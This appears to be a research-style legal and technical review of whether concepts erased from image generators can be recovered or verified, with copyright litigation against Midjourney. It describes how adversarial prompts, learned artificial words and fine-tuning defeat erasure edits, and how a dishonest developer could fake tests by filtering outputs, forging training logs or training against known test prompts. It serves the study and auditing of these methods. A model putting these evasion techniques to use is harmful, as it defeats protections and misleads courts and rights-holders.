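The auditors later repeated the test of cats erased with UCE, fixing every setting before generating new pictures. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, against none for the random control and 21 for the unedited model. This was a third of the unedited model's rate, compared with about three-quarters in the main experiment, and it fell short of the 20-point margin. In a separate sample, three people recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures after the intervention and 2 of 20 after the control, so the effect is real for cats but its size is uncertain.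 In a small trial on the newer model Flux, with a dog breed as the target, there were 11 detections in 48 pictures, against 8 for the control.

### Why recovery and failure both need care

The 94% rate for Seurat depends heavily on the detector's labels. He painted in small dots of colour, and the detector had to choose from a list of artists and a few general labels. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the list, the rate fell from 94% to 19%, while the rate for the unedited model's Seurats fell only from 88% to 75%. The intervention had therefore mostly restored the dots. Similarly, in some of the recovered bicycle images, repeated frames filled the picture and crowded out the person described in the prompt.

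Partial recoveries can also fall below the detector's threshold. One picture made after ESD-x showed a figure holding out a gloved hand as Spider-Man does to shoot a web, but in grey instead of his colours. A detector records that as a failed recovery, although the pose presumably came from something the model retained.

The recovered content may have come from the auditors, because they took the added activity from the original model and it carries information about the target. In an early trial, they added the features for "cat" while prompting the edited model for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without the intervention and 3 of 40 with a random one. If the added activity can put a cat into a picture of a dog, a recovered cat does not prove that the edited model had kept a complete representation of cats. At a minimum, the model can still turn a compact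 signal into fur, ears and whiskers. Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the target the weights retain.

A control experiment narrows the possibilities a little. Under one of the two rules, the auditors ran a separate test in which they restored features whose response to the target had survived the edit. The detector found the target in 4% of those pictures on average, compared with 22% when they restored the weakened features. The edits had evidently weakened something the model needs to draw the target, and restoring it was often enough to bring the target back.

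A failed recovery is even weaker evidence that a style or character has been erased, and Shi and colleagues write that it is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". Monet's recovery score was zero after all six edits, but the unedited model had produced a recognisable Monet less than half the time, so there was little to recover. When the auditors added the average difference in the original model's activity, instead of a few selected features, Monet's brushwork came back in 88% of pictures after ESD-u. Choosing the features by another method raised Spider-Man's score after MACE from 3% to 48%. A technique that learns an artificial word from 25 pictures restored Van Gogh's style every time after ESD-x, where SAE-Audit had recovered almost nothing.

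These studies lack the comparison that would settle whether the edited model retains anything of Spider-Man. A researcher could train a model from scratch without any pictures of him, apply the same intervention and see how often he appears. If he appeared as often as he does with the edited model, the intervention would be supplying him. Otherwise, the edited model must have kept something that the retrained one never had.

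### Concepts that return after later training

Users of open image models often fine-tune them, training them a little further on their own pictures. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether this unintentionally undoes an edit. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the edited models on randomly chosen pictures from the same broad category as the erased target, excluding the target itself.

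After the researchers erased Iron Man, he appeared in about 0% of test pictures with six of the seven methods and in 10% with MACE. Fine-tuning on other material raised the rate to 10% for ESD, 13% for a method called SHS, 27% for MACE and 37% for EraseDiff, while UCE's stayed at zero. These figures are rough, and MACE's has a margin of 17 points either way. Real people reappeared far more readily. When the researchers erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on others, recognition of the erased ones rose from 14% to 95% for ESD and from 4% to 39% for MACE, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% for UCE.

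UCE held up well under fine-tuning, yet it did worst against artificial words. This is probably because UCE redirects a name to something more general and changes little else. Later training on other subjects would not reconnect the name to the target, but the model can still draw the target when an input bypasses the name. An edit can therefore withstand fine-tuning and still be avoidance.

The researchers explain the return of concepts with a simplified, linear model. Let C be the directions in the weights that the erasure cleared, and S the directions in which the new pictures push the weights. The number γ measures how far S overlaps with C in the direction where they overlap least: 0 if that direction is at right angles to C, and 1 if it lies wholly inside C. After a successful erasure, the part of the push that falls inside C, written g, satisfies

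‖g‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − αₜ) √γ

where αₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise level t rises. Suppose the new pictures push in a single direction, at 60 degrees to C. Then γ is 0.25, and at a noise level where αₜ is 0.36 the push into the cleared directions is at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, where a safe update would give zero.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some of the erased concept inevitably returns whenever the two sets of directions overlap, but their bound supports a weaker claim. Because γ measures the smallest overlap, it drops to zero if training on the new pictures pushes the weights in even one direction unrelated to the concept. The bound also shows only that the weights move within the cleared directions, not that they return to their earlier values. It makes the experimental results less surprising but does not predict them.

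Fine-tuning an edited model on pictures that don't resemble the erased target can still bring the target back. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned the edited models on four photographs of one dog. With ESD, the share of gun prompts that produced a gun rose from 2% to between 6% and 24%, depending on the fine-tuning technique. With UCE, it rose from 8% to between 10% and 14%. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content after every erasure method they examined.

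These results are better evidence than the recovery tests that erased concepts remain in the model. Four photographs of a dog contain no information about guns, so any information about guns in the fine-tuned model must have been there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an edited model on pictures of Spider-Man would prove much less, because a model never trained on images of him could also learn to generate him that way.

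Some parts of the attention layers barely change during fine-tuning, so Li and colleagues propose making the erasure elsewhere. With their method, guns rose from 0% to 6% after the dog training, compared with 34% for the same method without this restriction. They acknowledge that no existing edit to the weights, including theirs, can guarantee that a model will resist deliberate retraining on the target.

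Midjourney runs its own service, so it controls every later change to its model and could repeat its tests after each one. It would have to, because an ordinary upgrade might bring an erased character back unnoticed. A developer that has published its weights can test only the version it released. Someone who adapts that version to draw a family pet may partly restore Spider-Man without knowing he had been erased. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer must erase a concept permanently, or whether responsibility passes to the person who revived it by accident. In the second Ultraman case, a Hangzhou court held a platform liable over add-ons that users had made on purpose, so the ruling does not settle who is liable for accidental restoration.

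Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that an erased object can reappear when the prompt doesn't ask for it. After fine-tuning, one model from which cars had been erased drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane. A filter that checks only prompts would miss such a picture. Erased objects reappeared this way in at least one test of each of four methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE.

None of the methods could erase more than one character without badly degrading the characters that were meant to be kept, so a planned experiment on what happens after a developer erases several characters was dropped. If that limit holds more widely, it would be optimistic to expect developers to erase even a few dozen famous characters, although the results for artists make this look feasible.

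### Memorised pictures

Everything so far concerns concepts, which a model learns from many pictures, rather than single training images that it has memorised. A model might have memorised one Spider-Man film poster and also learned to draw Spider-Man in poses that no artist ever drew. If his name were erased, a prompt listing the film's cast might still produce the poster, and removing the poster would leave the model able to draw him.

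In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that image models can memorise individual training pictures. They generated large numbers of images from the captions of training pictures, searched the results for near-copies, and found some close enough to identify the individual photograph. Artists and photographers could use this finding to argue that a model holds particular works of theirs, and developers had a reason to look for where in the model those works are stored.

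The concept studies do not show whether a model still stores a copy of a particular picture. Their classifiers and detectors check only for a recognisable cat, style or character. The restored *Starry Night* comes closest to showing this, but the researchers had given the model part of the painting. A claimant who argues that the weights store a specific work, as GEMA did with songs, would need a different test.

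Two papers suggested that a developer could find memorised pictures in a model and remove them. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced them to individual neurons, the small units that make up the network, and disabled those neurons without further training. It reports no significant loss of quality. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) found that different groups of memorised prompts led to largely the same neurons in Stable Diffusion, and that removing those neurons made the outputs less like the training pictures. If this were right, an edit could come close to removing a memorised work, because the developer would know which part of the model held it.

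*Finding DoRI* (2025) contradicts that conclusion. Disabling neurons or weights could not remove the memorised pictures without harming the model's output in general. Other inputs still produced the pictures, and those inputs were scattered widely across the space of possible text embeddings. Two inputs that produced the same training picture could cause quite different activity inside the network. Different methods for locating a picture also identified different weights.

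The 2024 and 2025 measurements can both be correct. Finding the same neurons for many memorised prompts shows that a method gives consistent results, but not that those neurons store the pictures. They might instead link a caption to its picture. Disabling them would then stop the caption from producing the picture but leave the picture in the model, much as UCE blocks a name. The 2025 result deserves more weight because that study tested this more directly, by looking for other ways to produce the pictures.

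*Finding DoRI* had more success with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the whole model against inputs that bring the picture back. This method no longer relies on finding a small set of weights that a developer could delete. Evidence that the picture is gone therefore comes from searching for it and failing to find it, and a more thorough search could still find it.

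## Whether a court or regulator could verify an erasure

When a developer claims to have erased Spider-Man from a model, its evidence is mostly that it searched for him and did not find him. Courts can accept such evidence because they do not require certainty. In an ordinary US civil case, the claimant must show that infringement is more likely than not, but a claimant who accuses the developer of disobeying an injunction usually needs clear and convincing evidence.

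The judge still has to decide which kind of search fits the dispute. Marvel might contest how often the edited model draws Spider-Man, whether its weights still encode him, or whether the developer did what it promised. The table lists the four main kinds of evidence. A white-box audit, like the one Shi and colleagues designed, is a test by someone who can inspect a model's weights and internal activity.

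| Evidence | Access the tester needs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output testing | Permission to send the model many prompts and pictures | How often the target appears for inputs like those tested | How the model responds to other inputs, or what its weights hold |
| White-box audit | The edited weights, and often the original ones | That someone can still recover the target | That the target is gone, since another method might recover it |
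| Comparison with a retrained model | The training data, the code and enough computing power to train again | Whether the edited model behaves like one that never had the data | That the outputs do not infringe |
| Process records | The developer's data lists, training logs and saved versions of the model | That the developer's account of its procedure is plausible | That the procedure worked, or that the records are genuine |

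### How many clean pictures are enough

Suppose an edited model still draws a protected character with probability p each time someone enters a relevant prompt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts in a row come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. In the Suno case, GEMA entered one prompt 176 times and submitted the closest match, so p = 1/176 will serve as an illustration. The court did not find that the song appeared at that rate. The chance that a tester who tries 100 prompts sees nothing wrong is

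(175/176)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57.

A test of that size would therefore miss the problem about 57% of the time. To rule out the rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs a clean run so long that a model failing once in 176 attempts would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

(175/176)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(175/176) ≈ 525.7.

The tester needs 526 clean pictures. The number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so ruling out a rate of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean pictures.

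Even a low failure rate matters for a large service. If a service made 20 million pictures a day and one request in 1,000 was for something like Spider-Man, it would get 20,000 such requests daily. It would produce about 114 pictures of him a day if the erasure failed once in 176 requests, and still two a day if it failed once in 10,000.

A rule that allows no failures also often rejects good edits. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts is well within a limit of one in 176, but it has a 41% chance of producing at least one bad picture in 526 and failing the test. If the tester instead makes 834 pictures and allows one failure, Marvel is equally protected, because a model at the limit still has a 5% chance of passing, while the developer's better model has an 80% chance of passing instead of 59%.

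### Why variety matters more than volume

The calculation assumes that the tester's prompts resemble those that users type. Suppose that 1% of relevant requests describe Spider-Man without naming him, and that the edited model draws him half the time for those requests and never for others. The overall failure rate is then one in 200. A tester who always types his name will never catch the problem. One who picks 526 different prompts at random from real requests and makes one picture from each has a 93% chance of catching it. With only ten prompts and about 53 pictures from each, the chance falls to 10%, because the sample will probably contain no indirect description.

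*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) measured how much indirect descriptions matter by testing five erasure methods on 206 concepts, first with each concept's name and then with descriptions ChatGPT had written without it. The description for the Converse logo, for example, mentions black canvas high-tops with a star in a circle. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the target, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three of the edits described earlier.

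| | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, named | 94.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Objects, described at length | 76.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |
| Art styles, named | 67.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Art styles, described at length | 10.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Brand logos, named | 42.7 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| Brand logos, described at length | 15.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

MACE's failure rate on objects rises from about one in 70 when the prompt names the object to nearly one in three when it doesn't. For logos, the failure rates barely change, but this is misleading because the unedited model also draws fewer logos from descriptions. The edits prevented 76% to 85% of the logos that the unedited model drew when a prompt named them, but only 27% to 34% of those it drew from long descriptions. A tester who does not run the unedited model on the same prompts can credit the edit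 for a missing logo that the unedited model would not have drawn either.

Wei and colleagues call the logos their "copyright" category, although companies mainly protect logos as trade marks. They did not test fictional characters. Spider-Man's costume is easy to describe, so test results for him may be closer to those for the objects than to those for the styles, but someone would have to run the test.

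Users can also supply pictures, either to edit them or to teach a model a new subject. In M-ErasureBench, Weng and colleagues used pictures of everyday objects to calculate artificial words that would bring the erased objects back. With words calculated on the edited model, the objects returned in 91% of pictures after ESD, 90% after UCE and 56% after Receler, the method that trains against hostile prompts. With words calculated on the unedited public model and then tried on the edited one, the rates were 41%, 36% and 12%. Adding slight random noise to the reference pictures raised these lower rates to 74% for ESD and 54% for UCE.

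An outside tester who cannot obtain the edited weights has to use a substitute model. For ESD, a tester doing this with the simpler version of this test would have found fewer than half the failures that a tester with the weights found. For a closed service, there may be no similar public model to use as a substitute.

The image-editing test described earlier, which supplies a picture as the starting point, worked just as well against Receler as against the other two edits. The result is little evidence of what remains in the weights, but a court concerned with outputs should still consider it, because a polished picture of Spider-Man still depicts him when the user supplied the sketch.

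Averages can also hide a failure to erase a particular character. When Weng and colleagues named the erased object in ordinary prompts, models edited with ESD still generated birds 10% of the time and cars 59% of the time. A developer could report a low average failure rate across a studio's catalogue even if the edit barely affected the studio's most valuable character, so each character needs a separate result.

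### Similarity scores and substantial similarity

Somebody must also decide which test pictures count as failures. In a US trial, the jury ultimately decides, or the judge if there is no jury. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that whoever decides must first filter out whatever copyright does not protect.

The rule described in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* would exclude a muscular body and a city skyline from the comparison but keep the web-lined costume. The next step, according to *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), is the intrinsic test of whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the "total concept and feel" of the two works substantially similar.

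Erasure researchers usually apply a simpler test than the one for infringement. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer yes or no to "Does this image depict the copyrighted character", followed by the name. That tests whether the character is recognisable. But a lawful parody is also recognisable, and a picture of a character like Wonderman could infringe even though nobody would call him Superman.

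Models of this kind also make mistakes on the simpler question. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven of them on 200 pictures each of Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Super Mario, including lookalikes that people had judged not to be the character. GPT-4o flagged every real Spider-Man when given no examples, but only 43% of the pictures it flagged showed him, rising to 57% with examples. GPT-4o-mini missed 30% of the real Batman pictures. If the model checking the pictures misses 30% of failures, a tester needs 752 clean pictures instead of 526 to rule out a failure rate of one in 176. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but a tester would have to measure their error rates before relying on them.

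In *CopyJudge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the legal test more closely. They used a three-step method that, according to *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022), US courts developed for computer code. One AI model breaks both pictures down into elements such as composition and colour, and another filters out the elements that copyright does not protect. Three more models then compare what is left and debate their scores for up to five rounds, and a final model uses those scores to reach a verdict.

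In a test on 60 pictures of cartoon characters, half of which the researchers had labeled as infringing, CopyJudge was right 92% of the time. LPIPS, the distance measure common in erasure research, was right 57% of the time, barely better than chance. This is good evidence against using LPIPS to decide infringement, but weaker evidence for CopyJudge, because the researchers picked the pictures by hand and probably chose clear cases.

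CopyJudge did less well on 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counted as infringement. It agreed with those labels 76% of the time. Based on the published scores, about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing, so a program that never found infringement would have agreed about 73% of the time.

Research on text has reached a similar point. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) presents PSALM, a scoring system based on EU copyright law. Its scores are consistent when two texts are very similar or very different, but less reliable on borderline cases, and they vary more for characters and pastiche. The researchers wrote the test pairs themselves, so the paper treats its results as evidence of stable measurement, "not of legal validity". Neither this paper nor the two image studies compared scores with the outcomes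 of real cases. A tester could reasonably use such software to sort thousands of pictures, but people should judge the doubtful ones.

### What a retrained model would prove

A natural standard for removal is a model retrained without Spider-Man, and Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) turn this standard into a statistical test in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They set aside several batches of data, train a model on a random half of the batches, and then use an unlearning method to remove that half's influence. An auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which batches it was trained on. If the unlearning worked, the guesses should be little better than chance.

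After many repetitions, the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a minimum value for ε, the tolerance in the definition of unlearning given earlier. This minimum was very small for methods with mathematical guarantees but often exceeded 50 for methods without them. At ε = 50, the definition allows two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is no guarantee. Gradient ascent on the forgotten data was among the methods that failed, although it had resisted recovery best in Lu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion, so a method can make a target hard to recover and still leave a model quite unlike a retrained one.

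The test can disprove a claim of unlearning but cannot prove one, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. It also requires repeated training, which was feasible for Sarmasarkar and colleagues because they used a small image dataset and text by Shakespeare. Few litigants could afford it for a large image generator.

A successful comparison would not settle the question of infringement either. Some researchers have proposed treating a model as safe if it is not much more likely to produce something similar to a work than a model that never had access to that work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) accepts that meeting this standard makes similar outputs less likely but rejects it as a legal defence. A developer cannot excuse copying Marvel's picture by showing that it would otherwise have copied a fan's version.

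### Why the weights cannot prove how a developer trained them

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no inspection of the weights can prove that a developer trained without a particular picture. Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the developer takes a small batch of b examples and changes the weights w according to

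wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/b) Σ ∇L(wₜ, xᵢ)

where ∇L(wₜ, xᵢ) is the change that example xᵢ calls for and η sets the size of the step. Only the average matters. If two pictures call for changes of 3 and −1 in some weight, the average is 1, and two other pictures that each call for a change of 1 have the same effect.

A dishonest developer can fake an erasure without changing the model. Suppose it has kept a log of every training batch and of the weights after every step. An inspector replays each step and accepts the log if the results come close enough to the recorded weights. The developer finds each batch that contained Spider-Man and substitutes other pictures that produce nearly the same average update to the weights, so the log now describes training without him. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular procedure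 under outside scrutiny.

Later work suggests that forging is harder than it sounds. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and the substitute batch has to match the average change in all of them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that current methods do not match closely enough to escape detection. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, for linear regression and one-layer neural networks, that the set of data that can forge a result shrinks proportionally as the inspector tolerates less error. An inspector who insists on a very close match is therefore much harder to fool. But Thudi and colleagues' basic point still holds, because a log shows only that an account of the training is plausible.

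The argument is about how the weights were produced, so its importance depends on the legal claim. It is a serious obstacle for a developer that must prove it removed a picture's influence. It matters less under the Munich court's approach, where the test is whether the model contains a song now, because a developer that forged its log would still have a model that reproduces "Daddy Cool".

Cryptography may eventually make process records more trustworthy. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it ran a computation without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging methods. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer ran the erasure. Experiments on edited image models give little reason to assume that running an erasure is enough.

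### Passing a test without erasing anything

The easiest way to pass an output test is to put a filter in front of the unedited model. The filter satisfies the law if only outputs matter legally, but the test results are misleading if the developer has told a court that it removed Spider-Man from the weights.

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested models that classify images and found that faked responses passed output-based checks about 97% of the time, while the models' internal representations stayed the same. Their own check, which compares the internal activity of the original and edited models, rejected more than 99% of the fakes, but it relies on the developer handing over the real models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, warns that a dishonest provider can manipulate the training data, the logs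 and the final model.

A developer that knows the test prompts in advance can also train the model against those and neglect the rest. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found a similar weakness in cryptographic systems for certifying models. Most of those it examined either did not specify when the developer learns which data the auditor will use, or assumed that the developer's model or training data was trustworthy. The remedy is to make the developer commit to its model before it learns the test prompts.

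### A workable test

A court or regulator could use a test that begins with a list of characters both sides accept. For each character, the list should give its names, the versions still under copyright and the visual features that Marvel claims. It should also include things the model should still draw, such as original superheroes and the 1928 Mickey Mouse, so that the developer cannot pass by ruining the model.

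The developer would then deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An independent tester, appointed by the court or chosen jointly, would select the prompts only after this deposit. The tester should draw many of them from anonymised records of real requests and add indirect descriptions, reference pictures and deliberate attempts to defeat the edit. The tester should keep results for ordinary and hostile prompts separate, because an order like the one in the Guangzhou Ultraman case concerns ordinary use. For a commercial service, the tester should run every test twice, with the filters on and off, to learn how much of the protection comes from the edit.

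Software could sort the pictures, and a panel could review everything it flagged along with a random sample of what it passed. The panel should not know which pictures came from the edited model. The workload would be manageable, because even reviewing every picture in a test of 100 characters with 526 pictures each, or 52,600 in total, would take about 146 hours at ten seconds per picture.

The judge or regulator, not the tester, should set the tolerance, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the harm and on what the developer could reasonably achieve. If the tolerance were one in 1,000, the developer would breach an order or a regulatory duty only by exceeding that rate, but Marvel could still claim compensation for the pictures that fall within it. Checking compliance with an order against storing a work, like the one in Munich, would take more than output tests. The tester would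 also have to try to recover the character with access to the weights, and fine-tune a copy of the model on unrelated pictures to see whether the character returns. If the character does not return, the judge would have good evidence of removal but no proof.

Every update to the model should trigger a new test with new prompts, since later training can bring an erased character back. The tester should also report every attempt, including failures. A model that fails on average once in 176 prompts has a 5% chance of passing the 526-picture test, but a developer that could submit it ten times without disclosing the failures would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

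## The lawsuits against image-model developers and what an edit could change

Hollywood studios and a group of visual artists are pursuing the main US copyright suits against companies that build image generators. None of these suits has reached trial, and no ruling in them so far has addressed whether editing a model after training would satisfy the law. The difference an edit could make today depends on what the claimants allege and what a US judge can order.

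### What the studios ask of Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles in June 2025. Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025) followed on 4 September, over Superman, Batman, Bugs Bunny and other characters. Judge John Kronstadt approved consolidating the two cases that November, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. The studios accuse Midjourney of copying their works to train its models and of giving subscribers pictures of their characters, and an edit to the models could affect only the pictures.

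Midjourney already refuses prompts for nudity and some kinds of violence, so Disney and Universal argue that it could also refuse prompts for their characters or screen the finished pictures. Warner Bros. Discovery adds that Midjourney could leave its works out of the training data. The first two measures are filters, and the third would require retraining. The studios come closest to describing an edit when Disney and Universal accuse Midjourney of failing to take "cost-effective steps to purge its Image Service" of the works named in their warning letters. Purging sounds like removal, but the experiments on erasure give little reason to think a developer could do it cheaply.

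Disney and Universal want an injunction that would bar Midjourney from copying, displaying or distributing their works, and from offering its image or video service "without appropriate copyright protection measures to prevent such infringement". An edit could count as one of these measures, but the injunction would still bar Midjourney from training a new version on the studios' films. The studios do not ask the court to order any model destroyed. Their lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they want Midjourney to stop copying their films and shows and are not trying to close the company, according to Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, a Ukrainian news report.

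An edit aimed only at characters' names would probably not be an appropriate measure, because both complaints include pictures made from prompts that don't name a character. "Classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman, Batman and the Flash, and "man in robes with light sword, movie screen cap" produced Luke Skywalker. An edit also wouldn't remove older pictures, so Midjourney would have to delete those separately. It displays subscribers' pictures in a searchable gallery called Explore, where Disney and Universal found Spider-Man and many other characters. Midjourney would also need to edit every version of the model it offers, since subscribers could choose between versions 6 and 7 when Disney and Universal sued.

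### Midjourney's defences and the evidence

Midjourney (2025) argued in its answer to Disney and Universal that training is fair use. It said its models learn general patterns from billions of images, only a small fraction of which may contain frames from the studios' films, and do not retrieve stored pictures. An edit would not change how Midjourney trained the versions in dispute, but it could help the company argue that later outputs do not replace the studios' works, as output controls helped Anthropic in *Bartz* and Meta in *Kadrey*.

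Midjourney also described its service as a tool that users direct, and said it cannot know whether a picture infringes without a notice from the copyright owner and information about how someone is using the picture. It gave fan art, experimentation and social commentary as lawful reasons to draw a famous character. This is the best argument against the Spider-Man edit, which would block those pictures too. Making such an edit would also be awkward for Midjourney after arguing that it cannot tell which pictures infringe. The company admitted that it had no measures specific to the studios' works but denied that the law requires any, so it could present an edit as voluntary.

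Another defence is the US safe harbour for websites, under which Midjourney said the studios should have sent it the addresses of particular pictures. That procedure suits the Explore gallery better than the model, because deleting one picture of Spider-Man from the gallery does not stop the next subscriber from generating another. A court may also doubt that a safe harbour for material stored at users' direction covers pictures that the company's own model produced.

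In its "unclean hands" defence, Midjourney accuses the studios of training AI on other people's works themselves. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, reports that the company wants the studios' internal documents as evidence of what the industry considers fair. In June a magistrate judge limited the request mainly to AI tools that make pictures or videos for consumers. Kronstadt questioned those limits at a hearing in August, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026). The documents could also matter for an edit, because if a studio's own generator has controls on other companies' characters, Midjourney could use those controls to argue about which measures are appropriate.

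The order of 29 September 2026 will give the studios much more detailed evidence about Midjourney's models. According to PayAuthors, the training data that Midjourney must hand over includes captions and other data about each file, and a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that the company has left nothing out. The captions could show which words the models learned to associate with Spider-Man. The studios' experts could then write prompts that an edit aimed at his name would miss. Midjourney would also have to keep its unedited models as evidence, so it could not erase him from every copy while the case continues.

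The two sides have agreed to judge the pictures by sampling. The sample will contain 385 records for each character, according to Twigger, in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, a podcast for litigators. This is the standard number for estimating a percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2, rounded up to 385.

If 77 of the 385 records showed a recognisable Spider-Man, the estimate would be 20%, give or take 4 points. A sample of this size works well for an unedited model that often produces his image, but is less useful for an edited one. An edit that fails once in 176 attempts on average would have about an 11% chance of showing no failures in 385, so a court checking an edit later should not simply reuse this sample size.

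The magistrate judge's June ruling could also affect how the court assesses an edit. He let the studios withhold the prompts that their lawyers tried but left out of the complaints, reasoning that these were very few compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, objects that this makes it harder to find out how easily the service produces a character. She suggests that if a developer offers evidence of its efforts to prevent infringing pictures, the claimant should have to show that those efforts failed. Under that approach, an edit would give Midjourney a real advantage, but only if the company had tested it well enough to offer such evidence.

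A trial before Kronstadt on any of these questions is a long way off. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports that the schedules the two sides proposed in October 2025 ran well into 2027. A ruling on fair use may come sooner in New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Midjourney and the video-model company Runway asked to file a 35-page brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A decision in that case would not bind Kronstadt's court in Los Angeles.

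### Whether withholding an edit shows intent

The studios first claim that Midjourney itself makes the pictures, which would make it directly liable for any infringement, whatever it intended. In case the court decides that subscribers are the ones who infringe, the studios also claim that Midjourney is secondarily liable, meaning responsible for someone else's infringement. Secondary liability can be contributory, which applies to a company that contributes to the infringement, or vicarious, which applies to one that can control the infringer and profits directly from the infringement.

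In March 2026 the Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who pirated music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler (2026), in *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement*, explain that a claimant must now show either that the company induced the infringement through specific acts, or that its service was tailored to infringement or had no other commercially significant use. A company is no longer liable merely because it knew about the infringement and did nothing.

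Midjourney relied on this ruling in July 2026 when it asked Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim without a trial. OpenAI had already succeeded with the same strategy, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). The studios replied that the ruling does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Midjourney answered that the studios had not alleged the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that Supreme Court precedent requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-October.

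After *Cox*, failing to edit a model should not by itself prove that a developer intended its users to infringe, because an image generator has many lawful uses and the developer has only failed to act. But that failure can support other evidence of intent. In *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court treated the companies' failure to develop filters as one sign of intent, alongside advertising aimed at people who wanted free music. The Court added that this failure would not be enough alone if the software also had substantial lawful uses.

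Removing a safeguard is more incriminating than never adding one. Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that Midjourney at first refused to animate many pictures of the studio's characters, then lifted the block in August 2025 and promised subscribers "fewer blocked jobs". If the allegation is true, Midjourney took a deliberate step that made infringement easier and advertised the change. Midjourney could reply that it was only fixing a filter that blocked too many lawful requests. A developer that edited Spider-Man out of its model and put him back after subscribers complained would face the same accusation.

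An edit helps a developer argue that it does not want users to infringe, but it does not cancel earlier encouragement. It would help little if the company still used pictures of Spider-Man to attract subscribers. Judges have had little time to apply the new rule. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes early decisions on claims against NVIDIA and X, in which the courts assumed the claimants' allegations were true. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, write that the majority opinion in *Cox* "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'" and expect litigants to find much to argue about.

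Vicarious liability is a separate risk because it does not depend on intent. The studios told Kronstadt that Midjourney's motion does not address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) reports that a court in another case, decided after *Cox*, still treated it as one of the two kinds of secondary liability. An edit could count against a developer here because it is evidence that the developer can control what users generate. The extra risk to Midjourney is small because the company has already admitted that it can moderate prompts.

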